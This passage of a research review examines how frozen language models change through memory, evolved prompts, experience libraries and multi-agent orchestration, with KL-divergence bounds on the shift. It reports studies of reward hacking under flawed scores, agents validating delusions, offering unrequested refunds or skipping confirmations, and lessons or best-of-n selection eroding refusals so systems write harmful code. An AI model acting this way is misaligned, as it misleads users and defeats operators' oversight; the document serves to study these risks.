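When someone upgrades to a larger model and keeps the old examples, the new model may get more out of the good examples and may also follow the bad ones further. But size is a poor predictor of safety-related behavior, because some of the most capable models that Liu and colleagues tested ignored the reckless examples and others followed them.

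### How the failures show in practice

Copied errors are probably the most familiar failure. An agent retrieves a faulty record, repeats the mistake, and stores the result as a new record that later tasks retrieve. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes this cycle in AgentDriver, an agent for autonomous driving. When the researchers added errors to its starting memory, performance dropped quickly within 500 runs, even though the agent could not store anything new. Distilling the attempts into rules does not necessarily break the cycle. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) that an agent can act on a faulty rule and then derive the same rule again from the result.

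Accurate examples can also hurt performance. In one setting in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), accuracy fell from 68.1% to 26.5% when the researchers replaced random examples with ones retrieved from training problems. The retrieved examples came from harder problems and were much longer. When the researchers used fewer of them, to match the total length of the random examples, accuracy returned to about 68%. Length was therefore a likelier cause of the drop than the content of the examples.

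A change of tone can be harder to notice, because it may appear in conversations that have nothing to do with the examples. In the study by Liu and colleagues, one test question came from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad. When Gemini's context included reckless advice as examples, it told the person to cut off all contact with friends and family back home. When the same advice was presented as document extracts, Gemini said that feeling isolated was normal and suggested learning some basic phrases.

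Mitra and Saluja (2026), in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, cite a finding by Liang and colleagues that agents with memories of harmless sessions skipped confirmation in later high-stakes tasks. Screening those memories for harmful content would not have helped, because they contained none.

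## Evolving prompts and building experience libraries

A model tends to copy raw attempts in its context, and in tests by Kwon and colleagues, a written summary removed the extra copying. Lessons and rewritten instructions influence the model differently because they are meant to apply to cases it has not yet seen, so their effect depends on how widely the model applies them.

### How Training-Free GRPO writes lessons

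*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes how the Tencent method learns from practice questions with known answers. The library starts empty. For each mathematics question, the model writes five answers with the current library in its context, and a scorer marks them. If all five get the same mark, the method draws no lesson from them because it has nothing to compare. Otherwise, the model summarises each attempt with the correct answer in view, works out why some succeeded and others failed, and proposes changes to the library. At the end of each batch of questions, the model reads all the proposals and decides which lessons to add, delete, modify or keep.

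The prompt for this last step specifies general lessons of at most 32 words, about strategy rather than particular calculations. Nothing enforces the limit, and one published lesson, on compass directions, has 53 words. After three passes over 100 problems, the library held 48 lessons. The method includes them in the prompt for every new problem, with an instruction that the model "MUST first carefully read and understand" them.

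One of the geometry lessons is to check that solutions "lie within bounded regions or segments, not on extensions". On a problem about two rectangles, the model without lessons answered 106.9. With the library, it reached an equation with two roots, 104 and 294. It cited this lesson when it discarded 294, and correctly answered 104. The lesson probably has little effect outside geometry.

One lesson in the team's web-search library is to look for official primary sources before secondary coverage. It helped an agent find a games company's own announcement of a weekly reward, but it could also affect other tasks. If a customer asks whether a product has known faults, the same lesson could lead the agent to check the manufacturer's page before any independent report.

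### What the lessons added to the scores

The main test used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a large open model, with a tool for running code. Learning took three steps and cost about $18. The team then ran the model 32 times on each problem from two years of AIME, with these average accuracies:

| Lessons in the context | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| Written by the model without practice | 79.8% | 67.3% |
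| From practice, without the correct answers | 80.7% | 68.9% |
| From practice, with one attempt per question | 80.4% | 69.3% |
| From practice, with five attempts and the correct answers | 82.7% | 73.3% |

Lessons that the model wrote without practice did not help, so the gain did not come just from having more advice in the context. Most of the gain also disappeared when the model did not have the correct answers to show which attempts were right. Kwon and colleagues, by contrast, found that true scores added little when a model saw its raw attempts. The gain on AIME 2025 amounts to 1.6 more problems out of 30. Running each problem 32 times averages out luck in answering, but repeating the learning might produce different lessons and a different gain.

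On WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information on websites, a separate library raised the same model's accuracy from 63.2% to 67.8%. The accuracy of QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, fell from 27.5% to 25.5%, and the team suggests that only a sufficiently capable model benefits. That comparison used only 51 questions, so QwQ-32B went from 14 correct answers to 13, and the number it solved at least once in three tries rose by one.

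The team tested the mathematics lessons on mathematics and the web lessons on web search, so the results do not show how either library would affect responses to unrelated requests.

### How GEPA evolves a prompt

A library grows by accumulating separate lessons, whereas GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) rewrites the whole instruction. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe the following loop:

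1. Put one simple prompt in a pool and score it on a set of validation cases.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the task with it on a few training cases. Record the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the scores, and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Have a language model read this record, diagnose what went wrong, and write a new version of the prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same training cases. If the average score improves, score it on all the validation cases and add it to the pool.
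5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average validation score.

If a system has several prompts, GEPA edits them in turn. An optional merge step combines the best-evolved prompts from different branches of the search.

In step 2, GEPA uses a Pareto frontier to choose which prompt to edit. It finds the best score on each validation case and keeps every prompt that achieves it on at least one. It then drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every case. Suppose prompt A solves cases 1 and 2, prompt B solves only case 3, and prompt C solves only case 1. GEPA drops C because A also solves case 1. It then picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, in proportion to the number of cases on which each is best. B has the lower average, but it may contain an idea that A lacks. When Agrawal and colleagues always edited the prompt with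 the best average instead, the mean gain on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, fell from 12.4 points to 6.1.

Across six tasks, including mathematics, fact checking and following precise instructions, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9 and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 53.0 to 65.2. The largest gain was GPT-4.1 Mini's rise from 38 to 69 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Prompts that GEPA evolved on Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, which means much of their content was useful to a different model. But with the merge step, Qwen3 8B's score on following instructions fell from 36.9 to 28.2, even though GEPA had chosen the prompt for its validation score.

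In the HotpotQA system, a model reads a summary of the first search results and writes a second query. GEPA replaced the starting prompt, a single line naming the two inputs and the output, with about a page of advice. The new prompt tells the model to look for broader or related subjects that the first search missed. For example, if the summary covers a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the model should search for the region. The model is also told not to repeat or merely rephrase the original question. This suits HotpotQA, where the answer usually needs a second article, but rephrasing would be the obvious remedy if the first search had found the wrong page.

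### Training a model to edit prompts

GEPA relies on the editing model's existing skill, whereas Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Evolve*, trained a model to edit prompts. One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct does the task with its weights frozen. A second copy, trained by reinforcement learning, rewrites the first copy's instructions.

The editor's reward is the prompt's score after an edit minus its score before. An edit that takes a weak prompt from 30% to 60% gets a reward of 0.3, while one that takes a strong prompt from 80% to 70% gets −0.1. Rewarding the final score alone would have favoured the second edit. When the trained editor is used, the system keeps a tree of all the prompts so far and can return to an earlier one if a later branch scores poorly.

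The team tested the method on turning questions into database queries, across five databases. Average accuracy was 57.2% with the starting prompt, 62.8% with GEPA, 65.2% with GPT-5 as the editor, and 67.3% with the trained editor. After training, the four-billion-parameter editor was therefore better than GPT-5, a frontier model, at improving another model's prompt for this task.

### What a task score reveals about distance

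All these methods keep an edit when it raises the score, and none has a term for distance from a base policy. As with the Tencent gain on AIME 2025, a change in score gives only a lower bound on that distance. GPT-4.1 Mini's rise from 38 to 69 on HotpotQA means the system moved at least 0.20 nats from its policy under the starting prompts. It may have moved much further, because a new prompt can also change wording, tone or refusals without affecting the score.

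Some features of these methods might keep the changes small. The prompts are fairly short, people can read them, the search takes few steps, and in the Tencent method the frozen model writes its own lessons. Experiments with flawed scores are a good test of these features, because flawed scores can reward changes in the model's behavior that its operator would not want.

### Searching with a flawed score

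In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on three tasks whose scoring they had deliberately made exploitable. Qwen3-30B-A3B answered the tasks, and more capable models, such as GPT-5.2, edited its prompt.

- In a multiple-choice test, half the questions contained a hint towards a wrong answer, and the score rewarded the hinted answer.
- In a conversation task, users asked about delusional ideas, such as streetlights that spy on them. If notes on a user's past conversations showed that the user trusted AI uncritically, the score rewarded agreement.
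- In a word puzzle, the model had to criticise its own solution. The grader read the criticism, so admitting a flaw could lower the score.

The team also computed the intended score, such as the share of correct answers on the multiple-choice test. It published the highest-scoring prompt for each task, with a separate one for each of six kinds of hint. These prompts exploited the flaw in 92% to 100% of the cases where it was possible. The prompt for delusional ideas scored 0.83 on the flawed measure and 0.46 on the intended one. It sorted users into believers and sceptics, then called for scientific-sounding support for the believers and a sympathetic correction for the sceptics.

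All these prompts came from runs in which the editing model had instructions to look for exploits. Without those instructions, GEPA still learned to exploit the hints, but its final flawed score on that test was 0.06 lower on average. On each of the other two tasks, only one of nine runs produced prompts that exploited the flaw more than 60% of the time. Biddulph and Carroll think the editing models' safety training made them less likely to suggest exploits. That provides some protection, but an operator could lose it by changing the editing model.

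*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback, and which begins to offer refunds that nobody requested. The researchers built 40 such cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good ratings before, against the interests of the user or the business. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the figure measures how readily models follow such a pattern but is weak evidence of how often one arises in practice.

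### Short, readable prompts and few steps

Short prompts can still have large effects. Biddulph and Carroll cut one of the exploiting prompts from 742 characters to 208, and its flawed score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. The shortened prompt was about 30 words, so it would fit within the limit for a single Tencent lesson.

Readability is more useful, because a person can find a bad instruction and delete it. On the word puzzle, GEPA's prompts led the model to avoid honest self-criticism in 47% of its answers. The rate fell to 25% after another model, given a description of the exploit, removed the passages that encouraged it. The rate was still 43% when the cleaning model had only a general definition of cheating, partly because it did not flag an instruction to leave out criticism. Reading a prompt therefore helps an operator most when they already know what to look for.

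Some prompts also change behaviour without describing the change. In the one word-puzzle run that found the exploit without encouragement, a model that checked the prompts found the exploit described in only 32% of the cases where it occurred, compared with 93% for runs with instructions to look for exploits. In another case, the cleaning model removed the main instruction to agree with delusional users but left advice to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and the prompted model kept validating delusions with pseudoscience.

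Agrawal and colleagues produced a more extreme example by running GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 while keeping the task description and the required answer format. The resulting prompt added a few pieces of harmless-looking trivia, such as that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of a number. This is a shift of at least 0.99 nats, nearly twice that of the refund shop.

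Agrawal and colleagues were trying to do damage, which is not the aim of an ordinary search. But an ordinary search also keeps whatever raises the score, even if no one can explain why it works. Wahi (2026) similarly notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that people can inspect a prompt and still struggle to predict what a small edit will do.

Taking few steps limits movement only if each step is small. Biddulph and Carroll point out that GEPA makes a few large changes where reinforcement learning makes many small ones. They tell the editing model that the current instructions are "likely incorrect" and invite it to write new ones that "diverge very significantly" from them. More rounds give a search more chances to find an exploit, but even one accepted edit can replace the whole prompt.

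A better reason to expect small changes is that the model writes its own lessons, which describe attempts it could already make. This applies to the Tencent method, although the correct answers come from outside the model. It does not apply when a stronger model writes the prompt, as in the experiments by Biddulph and Carroll. In some runs, they also trained a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B on the flawed score, with no KL penalty, and showed its answers to the editing model. On the word puzzle, this raised the frozen model's final flawed score by 0.18. The prompt had carried over some of what the retrained copy had learned, so unconstrained training still affected the model whose weights were frozen.

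Models do sometimes ignore a new prompt when it conflicts with another instruction. In one version of the multiple-choice test, the exploit was to repeat an earlier wrong answer, but the user's message asked the model not to rely on its previous response. Qwen3-30B-A3B often followed the user instead of the evolved prompt. When the researchers deleted the user's request, the average flawed score under one evolved prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

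### Safety after learning from harmless tasks

A search can also weaken a model's refusals when the score is sound and the practice tasks are harmless. Shao and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, work on software repairs for three rounds and write down strategies. They then gave it requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of them without the strategies and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The change in refusals alone means that the policy moved at least 1.65 nats, more than three times as far as the refund shop's.

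That test compared a context with strategies to a shorter one without them, so the extra length could have contributed to the result. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven frozen models lessons from harmless web or household tasks and then tested them on harmful ones. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose for every model on all three safety tests. On BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for web agents, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

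In a second experiment, where GPT-4o kept adding lessons as it worked, the rate reached 51%. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, almost the same as at the start. The other models tested showed a similar pattern, so the content of the lessons was the main cause of the increase.

The researchers then read the cases in which a model had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. In most of them, the lessons described how to carry out a task but not when to stop. In some, the lessons mainly corrected the format of the model's output, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously tried and failed. Such cases made up 5% of GPT-4o's switches on BrowserART and 26.5% on the household test. Part of the rise in unsafe behaviour therefore came from greater competence, which a check on refusals alone would miss.

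The rise from 37% to 50% implies a shift of at least 0.035 nats, about a fifteenth of the refund shop's. A team that looked only at this lower bound could easily dismiss a change that made one more out of every eight harmful tasks succeed.

When Zhao and colleagues added lessons from harmful tasks that the agent had refused, unsafe behaviour rose much less. But the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, because it had begun to refuse some of them.

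### Searching for safer wording

A handwritten safety instruction involves the same trade-off. In *The Safety Operator* (2026), adding one reduced the attack success rate from 26.5% to 13.8% but raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 11.6% to 19.6%. The study then used an automated search to reword the instruction, and 31 of the 65 candidates improved on both measures in a held-out test. The improvements were modest. One of the best candidates reduced unnecessary refusals by 4.5 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero.

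*Enmo Safety* (2026) applies prompt evolution to Claude Haiku 4.5, rejecting any new clause that raises the rate of unsafe behaviour on a development set. Over seven rounds, the system accepted two clauses, which together reduced refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7% and unsafe behaviour from 1.1% to zero. It rejected two others that would have raised unsafe behaviour to 2.2% and 3.3%. Because 1.1% is one case out of 90, this check can catch a large loss of safety but not a change in behaviour that occurs once in a thousand requests.

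One accepted clause has the model treat its listed tools and accounts as available in a sandbox, an isolated test environment where mistakes do no damage. If an operator used the same prompt with real accounts, the model would have a false reason to think its actions were harmless.

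## Coordinating several frozen models

When several frozen models work together as agents, a new instruction for one agent also changes the input of every agent after it. A program can also rearrange the agents without editing any prompts.

### How HERA rearranges its agents

HERA, Li and Ramakrishnan's question-answering system, runs its orchestrator on either Qwen-3-14B or the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini fills the other roles, including query rewriter, evidence selector, context validator and answer generator. All these models are frozen.

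For each practice question, the orchestrator proposes several arrangements of agents. HERA runs them all and ranks the runs by F1, then by tokens used, with fewer being better. If some runs succeeded and others failed, the orchestrator compares them and writes lessons about what made the difference.

An orchestrator could learn from this ranking to skip validation, as in the earlier example. If two arrangements answer equally well, the one without the context validator will usually be cheaper and rank higher, even if the validator's checks matter for something F1 does not measure.

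The experience library stores each lesson with the type of question it came from and a utility value. HERA adds a new lesson, merges it with a similar one, or replaces a low-utility lesson that it contradicts. For a new question, the orchestrator retrieves lessons from similar questions, starting with the highest utility and skipping near-duplicates. The paper describes utility as a success rate, but its pseudocode adds a point after each success and never subtracts one, which would favour lessons that entered the library early.

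When a run fails, the orchestrator attributes the failure mainly to one agent, and HERA rewrites that agent's prompt. If the runs keep scoring zero, HERA replaces the agent or inserts a new one after it, then ranks the altered arrangements in the same way. Learning can therefore change the plan, each role's instructions and the list of roles.

### What changed as HERA learned

Li and Ramakrishnan drew practice questions from four benchmarks, then tested HERA on those four and two others, Bamboogle and HoVer. Most of the questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The scores below are F1, except for HoVer, where the task is to judge whether the evidence supports a claim and the score is accuracy.

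| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini with one retrieval | HERA with Llama | HERA with Qwen | Best rival system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.3 | 57.9 | 63.0 | 68.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 35.1 | 55.4 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| MuSiQue | 19.6 | 31.1 | 35.8 | 27.1 |
| AmbigQA | 48.0 | 60.7 | 67.8 | 65.5 |
| Bamboogle | 42.8 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| HoVer | 48.0 | 60.3 | 67.4 | 66.6 |

The paper reports an average gain of 38.69% over recent systems, but the best rival on each benchmark usually trailed HERA by much less, and on two benchmarks it beat HERA. The two HERA columns are more informative about closeness to the base model. Changing only the orchestrator's model changed the scores by 4 to 9 points, even though GPT-4o-mini still did all the other work.

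The team also removed parts of HERA to see what each contributed. With the Qwen orchestrator, removing the library typically cut accuracy by 6% to 15% of its value, while removing prompt evolution cut it by up to 30%. The results with Llama are less consistent. On HotpotQA, F1 fell from 58.0 to 52.5 without the library and to 51.2 without prompt evolution. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it fell from 55.5 to 46.8 without the library but only to 53.3 without prompt evolution. The paper's main text nevertheless reports that removing prompt evolution cut performance on that benchmark by up to 30% for both orchestrators. Overall, there is good evidence that both parts matter, but the results are mixed on which matters more.

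On AmbigQA, whose questions have more than one reasonable reading, prompt evolution raised HERA's F1 but sometimes lowered the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer. Li and Ramakrishnan interpret this as a shift towards including more of the correct information, with some loss of precision. The library had the opposite effect.

The HERA paper tracks how the agents were arranged by drawing each run as a graph, with agents as nodes and handoffs as edges. As the number of agents grew, the chains looped back more often to check intermediate results. When the chains shrank again, HERA dropped repeated steps but kept a few of these loops. Token use on HotpotQA also rose and then fell, but token use on 2WikiMultiHopQA had no early peak.

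F1 per agent rose as the chains shrank, though dropping agents raises that figure even if the answers don't improve. The graph measures are normalised, so they show the direction of the change but not how many agents HERA added or removed. Because every benchmark tests factual answers, the results can't show whether learning changed what the system refuses to do.

### From single calls to whole runs

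Li and Ramakrishnan apply their closeness claim to the orchestrator and to each agent's prompt separately. Even if each policy stayed close to its base, the whole system might not, because by the chain rule divergence adds up over the calls in a run just as it does over the tokens of an answer. If six calls each diverge by 0.3 nats, the whole run diverges by 1.8 nats.

A shift of 0.3 nats can raise the probability of an act that the base policy performs 1% of the time to at most about 16%. A shift of 1.8 nats can raise it to 54%. That larger shift can also raise a one-in-a-million act to about 16%, and can make certain anything that already happened in at least 17% of runs. These are upper limits. The actual change may be much smaller, because some of the shift may affect only wording and a later agent may correct an earlier one. Still, a total shift of 1.8 nats rules out very little, even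 though each call on its own looks fairly stable.

The sum is correct only if the evaluator measures each call on the inputs it receives in the adapted system. For example, the refund shop might split its work between two agents. The first decides whether an item arrived damaged, and the second approves 95% of the requests marked as damaged and 5% of the rest. A new prompt makes the first agent mark 50% of borderline items as damaged instead of 10%. Approvals for those items then rise from 14% to 50%, even though the second agent's policy has not changed and testing it on its old inputs would show no difference.

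One of HERA's failures shows how an early step can redirect all the later ones. HERA was asked what Pavel Alexandrov and Valentin Turchin had in common, and the expected answer was that both were Soviet. The query rewriter changed the question to what the two men were known for, so the later steps worked on their professions instead of their nationality.

Safety rules can get lost in the same way. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for a safety constraint that loses its force during a run. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. For example, if a manager tells the orchestrator never to delete files without permission, and the orchestrator leaves this rule out of its instructions to another agent, that agent may delete a file while behaving exactly as its base policy would in that context.

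### New agents, tools and orders

The sum over calls assumes that both systems make the same calls in the same order. A fixed pipeline might have one agent that retrieves passages and another that writes the answer. If the operator adds a third agent to check the passages, every new run contains a call that the old pipeline never made, so the KL divergence of the new system from the old one, measured over complete runs, is infinite.

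This can happen even if the final answers are identical. Comparing only the answers may give a small, finite divergence, which is more useful for a system that only answers questions.

Comparing only final outcomes doesn't help when the new part can act on the world. If the old pipeline had no payment tool, it could not pay a refund, so a paid refund is outside its support at any level of detail. Reordering the steps can have the same effect without adding agents or tools. For example, a pipeline that always gets a manager's approval before paying cannot make an unapproved payment. It can if the operator moves the payment step ahead of the approval step, even though every model, prompt and tool stays the same.

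HERA is a partial exception because its orchestrator chooses the order by writing text, so its support already includes any arrangement of the existing agents, though not agents that HERA creates later.

An infinite divergence does not measure how much the change matters, since adding a harmless proofreader and adding a payment tool both produce one. To judge that, the operator has to look at what the new part can do.

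### Choosing one of several attempts

Best-of-n sampling, a common form of orchestration, has a useful bound. The system generates n independent answers from the same policy, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score.

To derive the bound, rank all possible answers from worst to best and give each attempt a position u between 0 and 1, so that a single attempt is equally likely to fall anywhere. The position of the best of n attempts then has density n uⁿ⁻¹, and its KL divergence from a single attempt is

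∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, the formula gives about 1.84 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many attempts the system makes, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer rarely comes up twice, as is usual with long texts.

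The bound holds even if the scorer is faulty. It also covers a language model that compares the attempts and picks one, because the system can only return a given kind of answer if at least one attempt was of that kind. This requirement limits how often a particular act can appear more tightly than the divergence does. If 1% of single attempts contain the act, an answer picked from 16 attempts can contain it at most 15% of the time.

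Selection can remove a behaviour much more easily than it can introduce a rare one. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, to improve a coding system that started as a single call to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. After 20 rounds of search on ordinary programming problems, the best workflow generated three programs independently and then used another call to choose among them. On requests for harmful code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate at which the system produced working harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

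Simple arithmetic gives a similar result for refusals. If each of the three attempts independently refused 36.3% of the time, and the selector always preferred a program to a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 4.8% of the time. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the team sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated attempts at one request very similar. Other parts of the workflow may have contributed.

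The selector also preferred more complete programs. One request was for software to send spam through a network of hijacked computers. Two of the three programs only simulated contact with the controlling server, while the third connected to it and waited for commands. The selector chose the third as the most consistent with the description. Adding a safety instruction to the selector brought refusals back up only to 13.1%.

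The fall in refusals implies a shift of at least 0.27 nats, and the bound for three attempts is 0.43 nats. A system can therefore lose most of its refusals while staying within a valid and fairly tight bound.

The bound covers only selection, so it does not apply if the system merges several answers into a new one or if later attempts read earlier ones. It also does not cover HERA's learning, or the Tencent method's, because the lessons apply to other questions. When selection happens repeatedly, the bounds add up. A pipeline with six steps that each return the best of 16 attempts could move by up to 11 nats.

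### Groups of agents that talk to one another

Agents that exchange messages over many rounds may also drift even when their prompts and arrangement stay the same. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that task success is 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones, and that detectable drift begins after a median of 73 interactions.

All these figures come from simulation. Rath modelled 847 workflows on the assumed behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude models and calls the results projections. The limitations section mentions financial services data and 18-month observation windows, which could suggest that Rath monitored real systems. Both the figures and the reported benefits of the paper's remedies follow from the simulation's assumptions. Rath also proposes an Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures, including the order of tool calls and the number of messages per handoff. These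 are sensible things to record, but the simulation can't establish which values would indicate a problem in a real system.

Experiments with real models show that drift depends heavily on the model. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten copies of one model discussed subsidies for electric cars. Each copy had a one-sentence persona committed to one side. In each of 20 rounds, the copies read one another's statements, wrote new ones and filled in a six-item survey. In a control condition, they answered the survey repeatedly with no discussion.

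In all five models tested without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side. After discussion, only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents were still on their original side. The GPT-4.1 groups stayed divided, and their supporters of subsidies became more extreme. Neither change would have appeared if each agent had been tested alone.

However, discussion was not always what made opinions converge. In groups with a mix of milder starting opinions, the spread of opinion among Claude Opus 5 agents shrank from 0.47 to 0.14 without discussion and to 0.16 with it. The study used only three to five runs per condition. Its control removed the task of writing statements as well as the discussion, so the study could not separate the effect of reading other agents' arguments from the effect of writing one's own.

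Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, separated the effect of conversation from the effect of the agents' briefs. They gave eight copies of Qwen3-122B private briefs about how to divide a budget, then had them talk in pairs for 30 rounds. The agents answered a personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets before and after the conversations. Summed over five traits, their answers moved about 0.92 points more than those of agents that had the same briefs but no conversations. This difference is small, about 0.18 points per trait, and it was almost the same for two different budget problems.

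A third set of agents wrote just as much without a partner. Their answers moved 0.69 points more than the idle agents' answers on one problem and 0.71 on the other, about three-quarters of the full effect. The remaining difference between talking and writing alone was not statistically significant. Much of the apparent influence between agents may therefore come from each agent's own growing context.

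Drift doesn't always increase with each round, either. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) placed agents with extreme values in groups of ordinary ones. After one round, groups running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had moved 2.5 points towards the extremists, compared with 2.8 to 2.9 for groups running on other models. The Claude groups then largely moved back, and the shift among their ordinary members fell from 2.46 to 0.74. In a scenario about a financial crisis, drift grew over all five rounds, while in one about an epidemic, more than 96% of it appeared in the first. Measuring only after the first round would have overstated the lasting drift in the Claude groups and understated the drift in the financial crisis scenario.

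These experiments used questionnaires and stated values, which an operator may not be able to collect from a working system. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose two measures that need only the messages. The first, closure, checks whether what one step sends is what the next step receives. The second estimates how much a message influences the reply to it:

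ε = I(A; S′ | S) / H(S′ | S).

Here S is the message an agent receives, A is what it sends back, and S′ is the next message it receives. The denominator is the uncertainty about S′ once S is known, and the numerator is the part of that uncertainty that A removes. If ε fell towards zero, the agents' messages would no longer help predict the replies.

When Hafez and colleagues replaced each message with another from the same conversation, ε fell by a median of 87% to 92%, so ε depends on which message came before which reply. But they had only eight conversations between models, and all 58 conversations between a person and a model involved the same author. Closure held automatically because their logs used one record for both the message sent and the message received. They did not measure drift over time and have not yet tested whether either measure changes before a system starts to fail.

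## Choosing between changing the context and changing the weights

An operator who has access to a model's weights can often get the same improvement by changing the context or by training the model further. Few experiments have compared how far the two methods move the same base model from its old behaviour, and not all of them found that changing the context moved it less.

### How far training has to move a model

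Most tasks have many correct solutions, and some are much closer to the base policy than others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues studied this with a small image classifier that had to tell even digits from odd ones. For a picture of an even digit, any mixture of the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 counted as correct. Supervised fine-tuning imposed one arbitrary mixture, while reinforcement learning rewarded every correct answer equally, which let the classifier keep more of its existing mixture. The team then tested how much of its earlier ability to recognise clothes the classifier had lost.

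When the team plotted forgetting against KL(base ‖ trained) on the new task, the results from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fell on one curve. The KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 for the size of the weight change. The team also calculated which mixture of correct answers was closest to the base policy. Supervised fine-tuning on that mixture caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depended on the classifier's final policy rather than the training method.

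In language models, the distance from the base model depended on whether the training text came from the model itself. On science questions, training the model only on its own correct answers kept it about as close to the base as GRPO, which also uses wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, which both use answers from outside the model, moved it further from the base for the same accuracy.

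Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and a trainer keeps only the correct answers. The resulting policy always succeeds, and its KL divergence from the base model is −ln p. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other policy that always succeeds is closer to the base. They also prove, for a simplified setting in which each answer scores 0 or 1, that reinforcement learning converges on the closest always-successful policy the model can represent.

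If the base model is right half the time, making it always right requires a shift of at least 0.69 nats. If it is right once in a hundred times, the minimum is 4.6 nats. These limits apply equally when a prompt makes a frozen model always succeed. The closest high-scoring policy can also be a bad one. Under the refund shop's faulty scorer, that policy approves every borderline request and is 2.3 nats from the base.

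Weight training therefore does not always move a model far from its base, although the evidence comes from models of moderate size. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open whether KL divergence predicts forgetting in the largest models.

### Measuring both routes on one task

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of context and training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. The model had to choose the right software tool for a user's request and call it correctly. It succeeded on 42% of requests without help and on 100% with an expert's demonstration in its context. The KL divergence from the base model was 0.68 nats with the demonstration and 1.26 nats for a copy fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

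This result favours changing the context, but the comparison is narrow. Each demonstration was a correct response to the request the model was answering, and operators would not normally have one. The trained copy had learned by supervised fine-tuning, the method that moved models furthest in *RL's Razor*. The figures are probably averages per token, because a rise from 42% to 100% implies a shift of at least 0.87 nats per answer.

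The paper starts from the same algebra as HERA's derivation. Unlike Li and Ramakrishnan, the team treats closeness to the base model as an assumption and checks it by measuring the KL divergence.

### Matching reinforcement learning with two tokens

A context can sometimes replace training almost entirely. Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of the pretrained Olmo-3-7B on a mathematics test from 42% to 78% by fixing the first two tokens of its answers. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. On the same test, the opening "Alright," raised the pretrained Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%, matching its trained version.

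The team found these openings without using any correct answers. It listed each model's 20 most likely openings, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems with each opening, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often. GEPA, which used correct answers, found a nine-token opening for Olmo that reached only 67%.

When the pretrained Olmo model continued the trained model's openings, it matched the trained model. When the trained model continued the pretrained model's openings, it scored only 43.7%, barely better than the pretrained model on its own. Editing a single weight matrix to make the pretrained model choose the effective opening by itself recovered much of the same gain.

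The frozen model moved further from the base than the trained model did at the opening. Forcing Olmo's two-token opening every time shifted the model by at least 1.97 nats. Training made the opening more likely but not certain, a shift of 0.68 nats. Answers averaged more than 9,000 tokens, so small differences in the trained model's later predictions could add up to a larger total, and we can't tell from these figures which version moved further overall.

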